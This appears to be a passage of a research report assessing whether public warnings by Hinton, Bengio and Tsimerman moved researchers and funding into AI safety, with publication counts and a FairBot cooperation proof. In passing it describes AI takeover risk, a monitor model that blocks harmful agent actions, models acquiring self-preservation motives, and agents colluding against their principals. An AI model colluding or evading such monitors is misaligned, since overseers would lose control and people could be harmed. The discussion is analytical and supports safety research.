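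In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton explains that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving Google anyway, but timed his departure in May 2023 so that he could speak freely to *The New York Times* on 1 May. Many people took it for a resignation in protest. He chose advocacy over a quieter retirement, and had begun to warn people before he left. In March he told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, as IOL's *Profile* recounts.

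His requests have varied with the audience. He pointed young researchers towards safety. According to Web Summit, at the Collision conference in 2023 he asked developers to "do empirical work" on how an AI system might try to gain control, and suggested that governments encourage companies to put comparable resources into this. Students in the audience could also have taken away different advice, because when the interviewer asked what careers young people should plan for, he answered "plumbing", meaning that manual work would survive automation longest.

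Hinton has also asked governments to make companies invest in safety, to fund safety research directly and to give independent researchers the resources they need, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he urged researchers to design machines that care for people as a mother cares for her baby, because he doubted that people could keep something smarter than themselves permanently obedient (The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). He sees a mother and her baby as the only example of a more intelligent being letting a less intelligent one guide it. His proposal is a research direction, but it is still far from a project that a researcher could start.

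Hinton told Fortune that researchers want to solve problems that arouse their curiosity, such as how to make a computer recognise an image, and don't start from the question of humanity's future. If he is right, a well-chosen problem, such as one from Levine's list of open problems for mathematicians, might recruit more of them than a warning in a television interview.

#### A gift for advocacy

The grant we can most clearly trace to Hinton's warnings funds further public advocacy. In January 2026 Good Ventures gave US$700,000 to support his work through the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a centre on technology and society at the University of Toronto. The university describes him as a global ambassador for AI safety and says the money will let him take part selectively in the most important events and conversations. The announcement does not mention research posts or student places.

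At the $400,000 per person assumed earlier for research organisations, the gift would have employed one safety researcher for less than two years, so Hinton's advocacy wouldn't need to recruit many people to be worth the money. But the gift should be credited only with advocacy he wouldn't have done anyway. There might be little of that, because he had already been giving interviews for almost three years without the gift.

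Hinton also says he wants the public to understand the dangers so that they can put "counter pressure" on politicians. A talk that persuades voters but recruits no scientists would achieve that aim, so it would be unfair to call his advocacy a failure because few researchers can be traced to it.

Roger Grosse, a Toronto computer scientist who works on AI safety, says that Hinton has given the risks "a new level of public visibility and appreciation", and that Hinton's long record of connecting AI with human cognition makes it harder for sceptics to dismiss them as speculation. Grosse is well placed to notice a change in opinion among researchers, because he divides his time between the university and Anthropic's alignment team. But he made these remarks in the university's announcement of the gift, where criticism would have been out of place. He also did not say that more students were asking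 to work on safety or that colleagues had switched to it.

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his earlier work on neural networks, and used the occasion to warn that systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control. He has since reached millions through programmes such as *60 Minutes* and Jon Stewart's podcast. The prize could have been a useful natural experiment, because it suddenly made one advocate more prominent and its timing was unrelated to events in AI safety. A jump in fellowship applications in the following weeks, especially from physicists, would have been good evidence that he was drawing people into the field, but no fellowship seems to have published figures detailed enough to check.

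#### Influence in the other direction

Safety researchers also influence Hinton. Christiano opened the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November and told the audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Hinton said he had been scaring people with the thought that AI might overtake them within ten years, but that Christiano spoke of the next 18 months, which was "terrifying". Hinton planned to pass this on to the leaders of the 27 EU countries, whom he was due to brief in Dublin that Friday, Freedom Bunker reports.

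The 2015 letter is therefore linked, through a grantee, to a meeting of heads of government, with Hinton near the end of that chain. His fame probably helps researchers who already have something to say more than it produces new ones. It could still help recruitment indirectly if governments respond by funding research, but the leaders in Dublin had come mostly to discuss how to catch up with the United States and China.

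### Yoshua Bengio changes his research

Bengio is the clearest case of a leading researcher who changed what he worked on. Press reports of the change are not always reliable. A BBC headline in May 2023 said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he denies saying. His own account, published that summer as *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, is more useful. It also describes how earlier advocacy had failed to move him.

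Yoshua Bengio had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of machines whose aims differ from their own. He understood the argument but did not change his research. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and expected it to work quite differently from the systems of the day. He was glad that other people were studying safety while he tried to give neural networks the ability to reason. One of his students, David Krueger, worried about the same risks and talked to him about them.

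When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two he was more impressed by what it could do, and GPT-4 seemed to him to reason even better. He had spent over two years on a method he thought might supply some of the reasoning ability these models lacked, so human-level AI now seemed close. He revised his estimate of when it would arrive to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Then he signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent reliably controllable.

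Bengio says the technology changed his mind and Russell's book only made him more aware of the issue, which is evidence against the power of advocacy. But other eminent researchers saw ChatGPT and did not change their work, so the technology can't be the whole explanation. Bengio had read Russell and argued with Krueger, so he already knew what the worry was when the evidence arrived. Without them, he might well have reacted more slowly or differently. Hinton's influence is less likely to have been decisive, because Bengio signed the letter before Hinton left Google. Bengio does credit a talk Hinton gave that May with explaining well why digital minds might surpass human ones.

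Bengio put more weight on emotion when he looked back three years later. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin, another host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had paid little attention to the risk because he wanted to feel good about his work. He said that love for his children overcame this, and that reason alone is too weak to do so for most people. Wiblin objected that explaining people's views by their feelings rarely persuades them, and that critics use the same tactic against those who worry about AI. Bengio may be right about himself, but his explanation may not help persuade others.

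#### From letters to a laboratory

The pause that Bengio called for in March 2023 did not happen. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that Bengio realised his public campaign wasn't enough and in the spring of 2024 began the work that became LawZero. If so, the campaign's failure helped bring a very senior researcher into safety work. But Bengio dates his new scientific direction to 2023, so frustration with the campaign may better explain why he started LawZero than why he changed topic.

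Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. He planned to step down as scientific director of Mila, the AI institute he had founded there, to concentrate on LawZero (The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*). By April 2026, he was spending nearly all his time on its research, apart from policy work.

The research aims to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a model trained to estimate what is true. An ordinary language model learns to predict what a person would write next, and may pick up human motives such as self-preservation as a result. Scientist AI would learn from mostly the same text, but LawZero would mark some statements, such as mathematical proofs and measurements, as established facts and the rest as things that somebody said. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the model should learn to explain why they write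 it, while giving the claim itself a very low probability.

Such a model could check the actions of other AI systems. If an agent proposed to delete a company's backups, for example, the model would estimate the probability of harm, and the system would block the action if that probability were above a set limit. Bengio argues that the model would have no goals of its own and no reason to lie about its estimate, because it only predicts. He also hopes to build safe agents from it later, by using it to predict which actions are likely to achieve a user's goal without doing harm.

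LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), published in July, gives the argument a mathematical form. The guarantees hold only if training meets certain conditions, and they don't prevent people from misusing the model. They also wouldn't apply to existing models that LawZero retrains to behave more like Scientist AI. Some listeners to the Wiblin interview doubted that such a system could compete with agents built to act, and critics worry that it will come too late. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of this research.

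Bengio has changed direction, but not completely. Before 2023 he was trying to make neural networks reason, and he now thinks Scientist AI might reason better than current models because it would learn how causes produce effects. If he is right, his safety research could also advance AI capabilities.

#### Who works there and who pays

LawZero started with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By July 2026 it had roughly 40 staff. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, hoped to reach 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually. Forty people would be nearly 4% of McAleese's 2025 count of the whole field, though not all 40 are researchers.

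Many of LawZero's research team have connections to Mila, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Mila is a general AI institute, so some of them may have left other kinds of AI research to follow Bengio, which would be the strongest evidence of recruitment in any of these cases. Others may already have been working on safety at Mila or elsewhere. LawZero could clarify how many changed fields by publishing what its researchers worked on before they joined.

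LawZero's early funding came largely from donors who already supported AI safety. LawZero (2025) named FLI, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. These donors might otherwise have given the money to other safety projects, in which case Bengio's reputation redirected funding within the field without increasing the total.

That changed in 2026. In February, Canada signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, according to Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (2026). Nvidia donated computing resources in July. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would together provide up to C$300 million for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to *Wspólny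 projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24.

Most of this money is probably new to AI safety, and two governments would have been unlikely to offer so much to a 15-month-old nonprofit without someone of Bengio's standing at its head. But the ministers also gave reasons other than safety. Canada's AI minister spoke of sovereign AI capacity, its industry minister of good jobs, and their German colleague of technological sovereignty. Bengio brought a project that suited what the governments already wanted, which a scientist who only warned them would not have done. The final amount may also be smaller, because the governments offered "up to" the stated sum.

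Bengio also helps direct money to other researchers. He sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British-led grant competition, according to the Government of Canada (2025). His advice may well affect more researchers than LawZero employs, but nobody can trace which grants he influenced.

### Pioneers who disagreed

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees with them about how dangerous AI is and has publicly dismissed the idea that it is likely to take over. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang has been blunter, particularly about Hinton. In September 2026 he called a 10% estimate of the risk to humanity "not grounded on science".

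LeCun supports some work on making AI safe. When Hinton proposed machines with nurturing instincts, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of something he had advocated for years. He wants systems that can act only to achieve goals people have set, within fixed guardrails. The guardrails would include obedience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not swinging a robot's arm near people when it is holding a kitchen knife. A student who followed LeCun's advice might do what many people would call safety research, but she would be less worried and might see it as part of ordinary engineering.

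Other researchers may have taken LeCun's reassurance as a reason to carry on as before. The best evidence comes from Bengio, who says that until 2023 he accepted the arguments, common among AI researchers, for setting catastrophic risks aside. After he became worried, he talked to people who thought all would be well, hoping one of them would convince him, but none did. Bengio does not single out LeCun, but his account suggests that confident colleagues can keep a researcher from changing his mind, at least while the danger seems distant.

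LeCun has attracted money too. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that his start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, less than three months after it began. That is more than three times what Canada and Germany offered LawZero, even before allowing for the weaker Canadian dollar. It will pay for many attractive jobs outside AI safety research. However, his investors were backing a technology they hope will handle the physical world better than ChatGPT does. They did not need an opinion about extinction to invest, and would probably have done so even if LeCun had never argued with Hinton.

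Case reports will tend to make the warnings look more influential than the dissenters' reassurance. People who leave a job to work on AI safety often explain the decision in a blog post or an interview, but people who considered the move, listened to LeCun and stayed put have no career change to explain. Showing that the dissenters steered people away from safety work would take a different kind of record.

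## Case report: bringing mathematicians into AI safety in 2026

On 23 July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, received a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He meant to use the attention. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes him as saying the next day, "I'm trying to direct people into AI safety as much as I ..." Less than seven weeks later, he announced a new institute that would bring mathematicians to California to work on AI safety.

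His appeal should be easier to evaluate than Hinton's, because an institute has a record of who came. But he made it in a year when AI systems were solving famous mathematical problems, which gave mathematicians another reason to consider leaving the field.

### From OpenAI to a new institute

Tsimerman was worried about AI before the medal gave him an audience. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* traces his concern to a decade of watching neural networks improve. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all of humanity. By the time of the prize he had also moved his research away from number theory and stopped supervising graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, according to Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), a Hebrew version of a *Wall Street Journal* profile.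 None of the other three medallists announced such a drastic change. One planned to carry on with differential equations, another wanted to try out AI, and the third had no idea what she would do next.

Accounts of Jacob Tsimerman's involvement with OpenAI conflict. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reported on 31 July that he would leave for San Francisco in the coming weeks because he thought an AI laboratory was the best place to work on safety. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, wrote on 8 September that he had taken leave from the university to work at OpenAI. Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview for a German newspaper, says he announced the OpenAI job and then founded the institute "instead".

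Jackson's version is probably right, because it is the latest of the three and Tsimerman could have spent only a few weeks at OpenAI between the two announcements. He may have taken leave for one job and used it for the other, which would explain Hemmadi's version. In any case, the institute became his main work, although he says it will cooperate with OpenAI and other AI companies.

Tsimerman founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell started at Berkeley. Hemmadi reports that MAISI will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, to learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced models. Jackson describes a wider intake, with dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other subjects. The first research semester is due to start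 in January 2027.

MAISI will work much like a university mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. Its researchers will publish lecture notes or blog posts when peer review would take too long. Tsimerman told Be Giant that MAISI would be "thrilled to be scooped" by someone who solved the problem first. That attitude suits a tenured professor better than a postdoctoral researcher, who needs papers to get a permanent job.

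The first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, which approved the grant in 12 days and cites it as an example of its faster decisions. That is little time to find out whether mathematicians will really change topic, but a slow investigation might have made MAISI miss its January start. At the $400,000 per person per year assumed earlier, 30 people for half a year would cost $6 million, so the grant would pay for one semester and part of another. It would last longer if visiting professors kept their university salaries. MAISI is looking for more funders.

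Tsimerman has kept up his advocacy, appealing for restraint as well as for researchers. In the week after the prize, he welcomed an open letter in which employees of frontier AI companies called for a way to pause or slow AI development. On 30 November, he made his case in *Time* (Tsimerman (2026), *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*).

### What mathematicians are supposed to contribute

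In *AI Safety and Mathematics*, a talk abstract, Tsimerman argues that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligent system safe, and that mathematicians are comfortable working on problems without knowing the answer. Good policy and security would not be enough, Tsimerman writes, because designing and directing such a system to behave well would still be extremely hard.

Much of the work is finding exact definitions. Levine imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind, because whoever specified the task left a gap. A similar gap in the instructions for an AI agent with access to a bank account could cost a lot of money.

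One of Levine's research questions is when two AI agents can trust each other. Suppose two companies' agents must simultaneously decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each company gains $3 million. If both defect, each gains $1 million. If only one defects, its company gains $5 million and the other company gets nothing. Whatever the other agent does, an agent earns its company more by defecting, so both defect and each company gains $1 million instead of $3 million. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

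Programs have an option that people lack, which is to read each other's source code before choosing. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Nobody could exploit it, but one extra space in the code would make it defect against a program that behaves identically. Another program, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting to prove something about the other. In fact they both cooperate. The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, and goes roughly like this:

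1. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, then both FairBots cooperate." S refers to itself, but logicians know how to write such sentences in the language of arithmetic.
2. Suppose S has a proof. A computer could check that proof line by line, so the statement "S has a proof" is provable too. Put the two together and you have a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
3. Each FairBot is searching for exactly that. If such a proof exists, both find it and cooperate.
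4. So if S has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. But that is what S claims, and steps 2 and 3 have just proved it.
5. Since S has a proof, both FairBots cooperate.

FairBot also cannot be exploited by a defector as long as the logical system proves only true statements about programs, because the system then contains no proof that the defector will cooperate. Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein, two of the researchers who proved these results, also won grants in the 2015 competition.

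The original FairBot may search forever for a proof. Critch, MAISI's co-founder, analysed a version that looks only at proofs up to a fixed length, and two copies of it cooperate if the limit is high enough. The first open problem in Levine's collection is, in essence, to find out how high. Suppose a proof of *k* symbols establishes that if a statement P is provable, then P is true. How many symbols might the shortest proof of P itself need? When *k* is 1,000, growth like *k*² would mean about a million symbols, which a computer can easily store and check. Growth like 2 to the power *k* would mean a number of symbols 302 digits long, and no real agent could use the theorem. A newcomer could start by programming two simple agents and recording the lowest limit at which they cooperate.

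An answer would help designers work out when agents acting for different people can make reliable deals. It might also show when agents could collude against the people they work for, which Levine considers a serious hazard because people might not be able to detect it.

Nobody can prove much about what today's AI agents will do, because they run on neural networks with billions of parameters. Levine describes methods that require less than a proof. One agent could run the other's code and respond to the result, or assign probabilities to statements that nobody has proved yet. But FairBot is still far from any product, and critics of this kind of research think many of its problems are either too vague or too hard to be useful. In the early 2010s, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told people that alignment was more of a mathematical problem than a programming one,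 but the institute later mostly gave up hope of solving its technical problems in time.

AI systems can also do some of this mathematics. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that Resolution, the new organisation that received Coefficient's $160 million, used AI agents to translate some difficult geometry into a form a computer can check. Resolution hopes the result will help explain how neural networks generalise from their training data. A researcher and some agents drew up a 112-page plan, and more agents carried it out. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced roughly 600,000 lines of code.

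The researcher still had to choose the problem and help plan the work. Many mathematicians expect that inventing concepts and asking good questions will remain human work for longer than proving theorems. Tsimerman doubts this, and told Understanding AI that people had wrongly said similar things about each earlier stage of AI progress. If he is right, MAISI's visitors may have only a few years in which their ideas make a difference. That would justify his hurry but weaken the case for spending years retraining first.

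### Other invitations to mathematicians

People in AI safety were hoping to recruit mathematicians well before 2026. *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*, a forum question from a self-described "hopelessly pure mathematician", links to a June 2022 question about whether anyone had tried to convince Terence Tao to work on alignment. Tao, perhaps the most famous living mathematician, gave prominent lectures on AI in 2026, but they were about what AI means for mathematics.

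Lionel Levine of Cornell spoke about AI safety at a Cambridge mathematics institute in October 2024 (Levine). The stated purpose of his survey, dated 13 September 2026, is to recruit mathematicians. He arranged it by mathematical field so that a probabilist, for example, can go straight to suitable problems. He also maintains a public collection of open problems and research agendas, to which anyone can submit solutions, corrections or new problems. Claude and GPT generated over 100 pages of the collection, so its quality probably varies.

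A mathematician can try one of these problems in an afternoon without asking for leave or moving to California. That makes the collection an easy way to reach many people, but trying a problem commits them to little. Someone might solve a problem in logic because she likes it and then go back to her old work.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is closer to MAISI. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs (a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why); the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. They want to do for AI safety what they and other researchers have done in fields such as cryptography, where early codes were repeatedly attacked and repaired until researchers defined exactly what security meant and designed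 codes that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. RESI argues that testing an AI system can reveal failures but cannot rule out a whole class of them.

The comparison with cryptography is attractive, but cryptographers had an easier job in two respects. They could design a code from scratch to meet their definition, whereas AI companies train systems whose workings they don't understand. It is also easier to define "an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message" exactly than "the system does no harm". RESI would count proofs that a goal is unachievable as progress, which is sensible because such a proof could stop others from wasting years on it. It plans to protect the credit and careers of junior researchers, while MAISI's indifference to credit might put some people off. RESI has drawn at least two eminent cryptographers towards AI safety. Kalai was already working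 on it.

Two public efforts are smaller or more scattered. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a six-week programme, in November and December 2025. Its organisers believed that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way to start. Because the programme has ended, they could already provide the kind of follow-up figures that MAISI can't. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each, on topics such as checking the safety of AI hardware (ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*). The total is at most £7.5 million, roughly the size of MAISI's first grant.

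### Fear for the profession

In 2026, mathematicians had reasons to worry about their future. In May an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which hundreds of professionals had failed to settle. In October OpenAI released 722 research papers, though it has since retracted some because of mistakes. On 20 November another Anthropic mathematician claimed to have solved the generalised Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The solution runs to about 250,000 pages, so it will take people a long time to check, according to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*.

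Job security can hardly explain Tsimerman's move to AI safety, though other mathematicians who make the move in such a year may simply be looking for a subject with a future. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* quotes him as saying earlier in 2026 that AI would make "being a mathematician not a profession anymore". But a Fields medallist with a professorship would be among the last to lose his job, and his paper on human extinction came out before most of these results.

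Other mathematicians seem to be motivated more by fear for their profession, at least according to one who has been trying to persuade colleagues that AI could kill everyone. In 2025 these colleagues reacted with disbelief. In the summer of 2026 they also asked what they should do, but most were worried about their work, and some leading researchers were moving to OpenAI without having thought seriously about extinction. About 20 friends and colleagues came to put the chance of catastrophe above 5%, but it is unclear how many of them changed what they work on.

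If this account is typical, fear for the profession pushes mathematicians towards AI but not necessarily towards safety. Advocacy might then help by redirecting people who are already leaving, but it could also misdirect them. The same mathematician thinks it would be much easier to talk colleagues out of joining AI companies than to get them to do alignment research. On that view, Tsimerman's announcement in July set an awkward example, because people may have concluded from it that worried mathematicians should go to OpenAI, although his institute gives them another option.

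Press interviews suggest that the fear was far from universal in the summer. Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at the congress in Philadelphia where Tsimerman received his medal, and many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own research in the near future. Yu Deng, another of the new medallists, expected mathematicians to go on supplying theories while AI worked out technical details. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon said that early-career mathematicians were generally more anxious. Opinion may have become more pessimistic since. In October Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, said that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*). By November a panel at MIT was discussing the "mathocalypse" (Chu, 2026, *Following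 the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*).

Both motives can come up in a single conversation. Mike Winer gave up a promising career in physics in 2024 to join the Alignment Research Center, which has eight employees. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian account of a *New York Times* report, describes him presenting the center's work to visiting mathematicians from the University of California, Berkeley. When he asked whether it made sense, they said nothing. He then told them that AI was advancing faster than he had expected and might be heading for catastrophe. Reese Pathak, a postdoctoral researcher in statistics, replied that AI systems were solving problems in hours that he had thought would take him years. Winer said he had been through that too and it hurt his pride, but he was much more worried about everyone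 he knew dying.

Xiaoyu He, a mathematician who has written about existential risk for his colleagues, thinks they are focusing on the wrong part of the story. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes his complaint that headlines about the end of mathematics overlook Tsimerman's move into safety, and his view that mathematicians cope with heavy subjects by concentrating on enticing puzzles. The essay then says it will discuss only the future of mathematics, which lends some support to his complaint. If he is right about puzzles, Levine's problems are a good way to attract mathematicians, though they could also become another way to avoid thinking about the danger.

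Which mathematicians move, and where they go, would help to tell the two explanations apart. If they mainly fear for their careers, they should be willing to take any good job in AI, and the youngest should move first. If they mainly worry about safety, they should include tenured professors and should turn down attractive work on AI for mathematics, which is plentiful. The Simons Foundation has a $15 million programme on AI in mathematics, which does not cover safety. MAISI hopes for 30 people at a time. By comparison, The Indian Express reports that eight Chinese institutions launched an alliance in October, named after the Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau, that aims to build a network of over 1,000 scientists working on AI for mathematics.

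MAISI is recruiting faculty, so fear of unemployment probably explains less of its intake than it would for a programme for doctoral students. Professors may still feel that AI has made their work pointless. Worries about redundancy and superintelligence also reinforce each other, because a machine that proves a hard theorem in an afternoon makes both more plausible.

### Which figures would show success

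A year after its first semester, MAISI should be able to publish how many faculty attended, how many changed topic, and how many were still working on AI safety. Even if all 30 kept working on AI safety, they would add only about 5% to McAleese's figure of 600 technical FTEs, but they would be senior people, whom the field lacks.

The first figure should leave out anyone who already worked on safety. For the second, MAISI could ask how participants divided their research time before and after the semester, since counting only publications would miss much of the work if it appears in lecture notes and blog posts. The third is the most important, because a professor who goes home returns to her old collaborators, students and seminars. Any doctoral students she then takes on in AI safety should count too. MAISI should also report how many visitors take jobs developing AI capabilities, which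 is a real possibility after a semester among engineers from frontier AI companies.

Suppose 30 professors attend and eight of them already worked on safety. Of the other 22, 14 start a safety project, and seven still spend at least half their research time on safety a year later. Suppose MAISI also accepted 22 similar professors who couldn't come, and two of them were spending that much time on safety a year later anyway. The semester would account for roughly five of the seven. At a total cost of $6 million, that would be $1.2 million for each additional professor, which is expensive compared with a fellowship but perhaps reasonable for someone who can supervise others for decades.

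This comparison would also control for much of the rival explanation, because the professors who stayed at home would have read the same news about AI and mathematics. It would not measure the effect of Tsimerman's public appeal, since both groups would have heard that too. To measure that, MAISI would have to ask applicants whether they had considered working on safety before 23 July.

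## Publication records before and after the public warnings

At ten leading AI conferences, the share of accepted papers about safety rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 6.4% in 2025. Thousands of researchers therefore wrote about safety in the two years after Hinton, Bengio and others began to warn the public. But ChatGPT came out a few months before the warnings, and nobody seems to have published a study that separates the effects of the two. The existing figures suggest that the technology mattered more than the warnings.

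### What counts as a safety paper

AI safety has no standard journal and no category of its own in the main databases, so counting safety papers means picking them out of AI research as a whole. The simplest way is to search for keywords, but this also picks up many papers that aren't about safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning in "safe", "robust" or "align", and also followed citations from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 papers and screened them by hand, first by abstract and then by full text, keeping 383, or about one in seven.

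Nobody can check millions of articles by hand. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project, trained a classifier instead. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, it worked like this:

1. Staff read sample articles and labelled each one as safety research or not.
2. ETO wrote simple rules for predicting those labels, mostly from keywords, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time.
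3. The rules together gave rough labels to a training set.
4. ETO trained a classifier on the rough labels, tested it on articles that staff had labelled, and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database.

More recent counts skip the training and instead give a general-purpose language model a definition to apply to each title and abstract. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper by Silva and Serena Oduro on how little safety research deals with harm to Black people, used two DeepSeek models this way. A model from another company gave the same answer as they did 98% of the time on whether a paper was a candidate for safety or ethics at all. The rate fell to 85% on whether that concern was one of the paper's main aims, and much of that agreement could be chance because most candidates passed this second test.

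Differences in definition probably change the totals more than differences in method. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's list of influential safety papers includes a benchmark for how well a model copes with corrupted inputs, such as blurred photographs. ETO's definition would include this paper too, because it covers noise and corruption in the input data. Silva reserves "safety" for work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems, and puts the robustness of a model that only classifies images in a separate class called reliability.

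Silva reviewed 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) had classed as safety. Silva classed only 27% of them as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Counting reliability as safety would have raised the safety share to 58%.

Definitions can also exclude papers that most people in the field would call central. ETO normally leaves out research agendas, such as the list of priorities that Stuart Russell helped write in 2015. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used that list as one of their 11 starting points.

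### Growing totals, small shares

ETO has published three editions of its count. The first, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with output growing by 315% over the period. The second, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312% and an especially big jump in 2023. In both editions, safety made up about 2% of AI research. AI research as a whole was also growing, and a share pooled over six years doesn't show any rise within that period.

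The newest edition, ETO's *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024. It gives no total, but it lists 11,829 articles with American authors as 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine as roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles in total. Safety's share would then be nearly 3%. This may be a real increase from 2%, but the figures are rounded and ETO has improved its database since the earlier editions.

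Three other counts cover only the main AI conferences. One of them, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, is a forum post that BlueDot supported with a rapid grant.

| Count | Years | Papers examined | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, newest edition (implied) | 2019–2024 | about 2 million | about 56,000 | about 3% |
| Roytburg and Miller, 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | 102,329 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
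| Silva, 10 conferences | 2020–2025 | 69,290 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, 3 conferences | 2019–2026 | 55,794 | 2,328 | 4.2% |

The similarity between the shares is partly a coincidence. Silva would reject most of the papers that Roytburg and Miller count as safety, and Roytburg and Miller's total leaves out another 609 papers that mix safety and ethics. The last two counts agree more closely on what safety is, but they rely on nearly the same definitions and on models from the same company, so they could easily share errors.

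Yearly figures are more useful here than pooled ones. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* puts safety's share at 0.3% in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, with the steepest rise between 2023 and 2024. Some of this could be due to researchers moving between conferences. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) finds that specialists in language processing have been publishing less at their own conferences, and their safety papers may now appear at the general ones. But Silva includes both kinds of conference and finds much the same pattern:

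| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

These conferences accepted 1,282 safety papers in 2025. If safety had kept its 2020 share, the conferences' growth alone would have brought the number to about 100, three times as many as in 2020. Whatever the cause, research at these conferences has clearly shifted towards safety.

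### Was it the warnings or ChatGPT?

The simplest way to test whether the warnings had an effect is to extend the trend from before May 2023 and compare it with the later figures. Safety's share grew by about 45% a year from 2020 to 2023. At that rate it would have reached 2.2% in 2024 and 3.1% in 2025. The actual shares were much higher, a difference of about 900 papers over the two years. The trend is shaky because it starts from only 34 papers.

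The warnings can't account for all 900, because researchers also had a new kind of system to study after ChatGPT's release. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024, and output grew 886% over that period.

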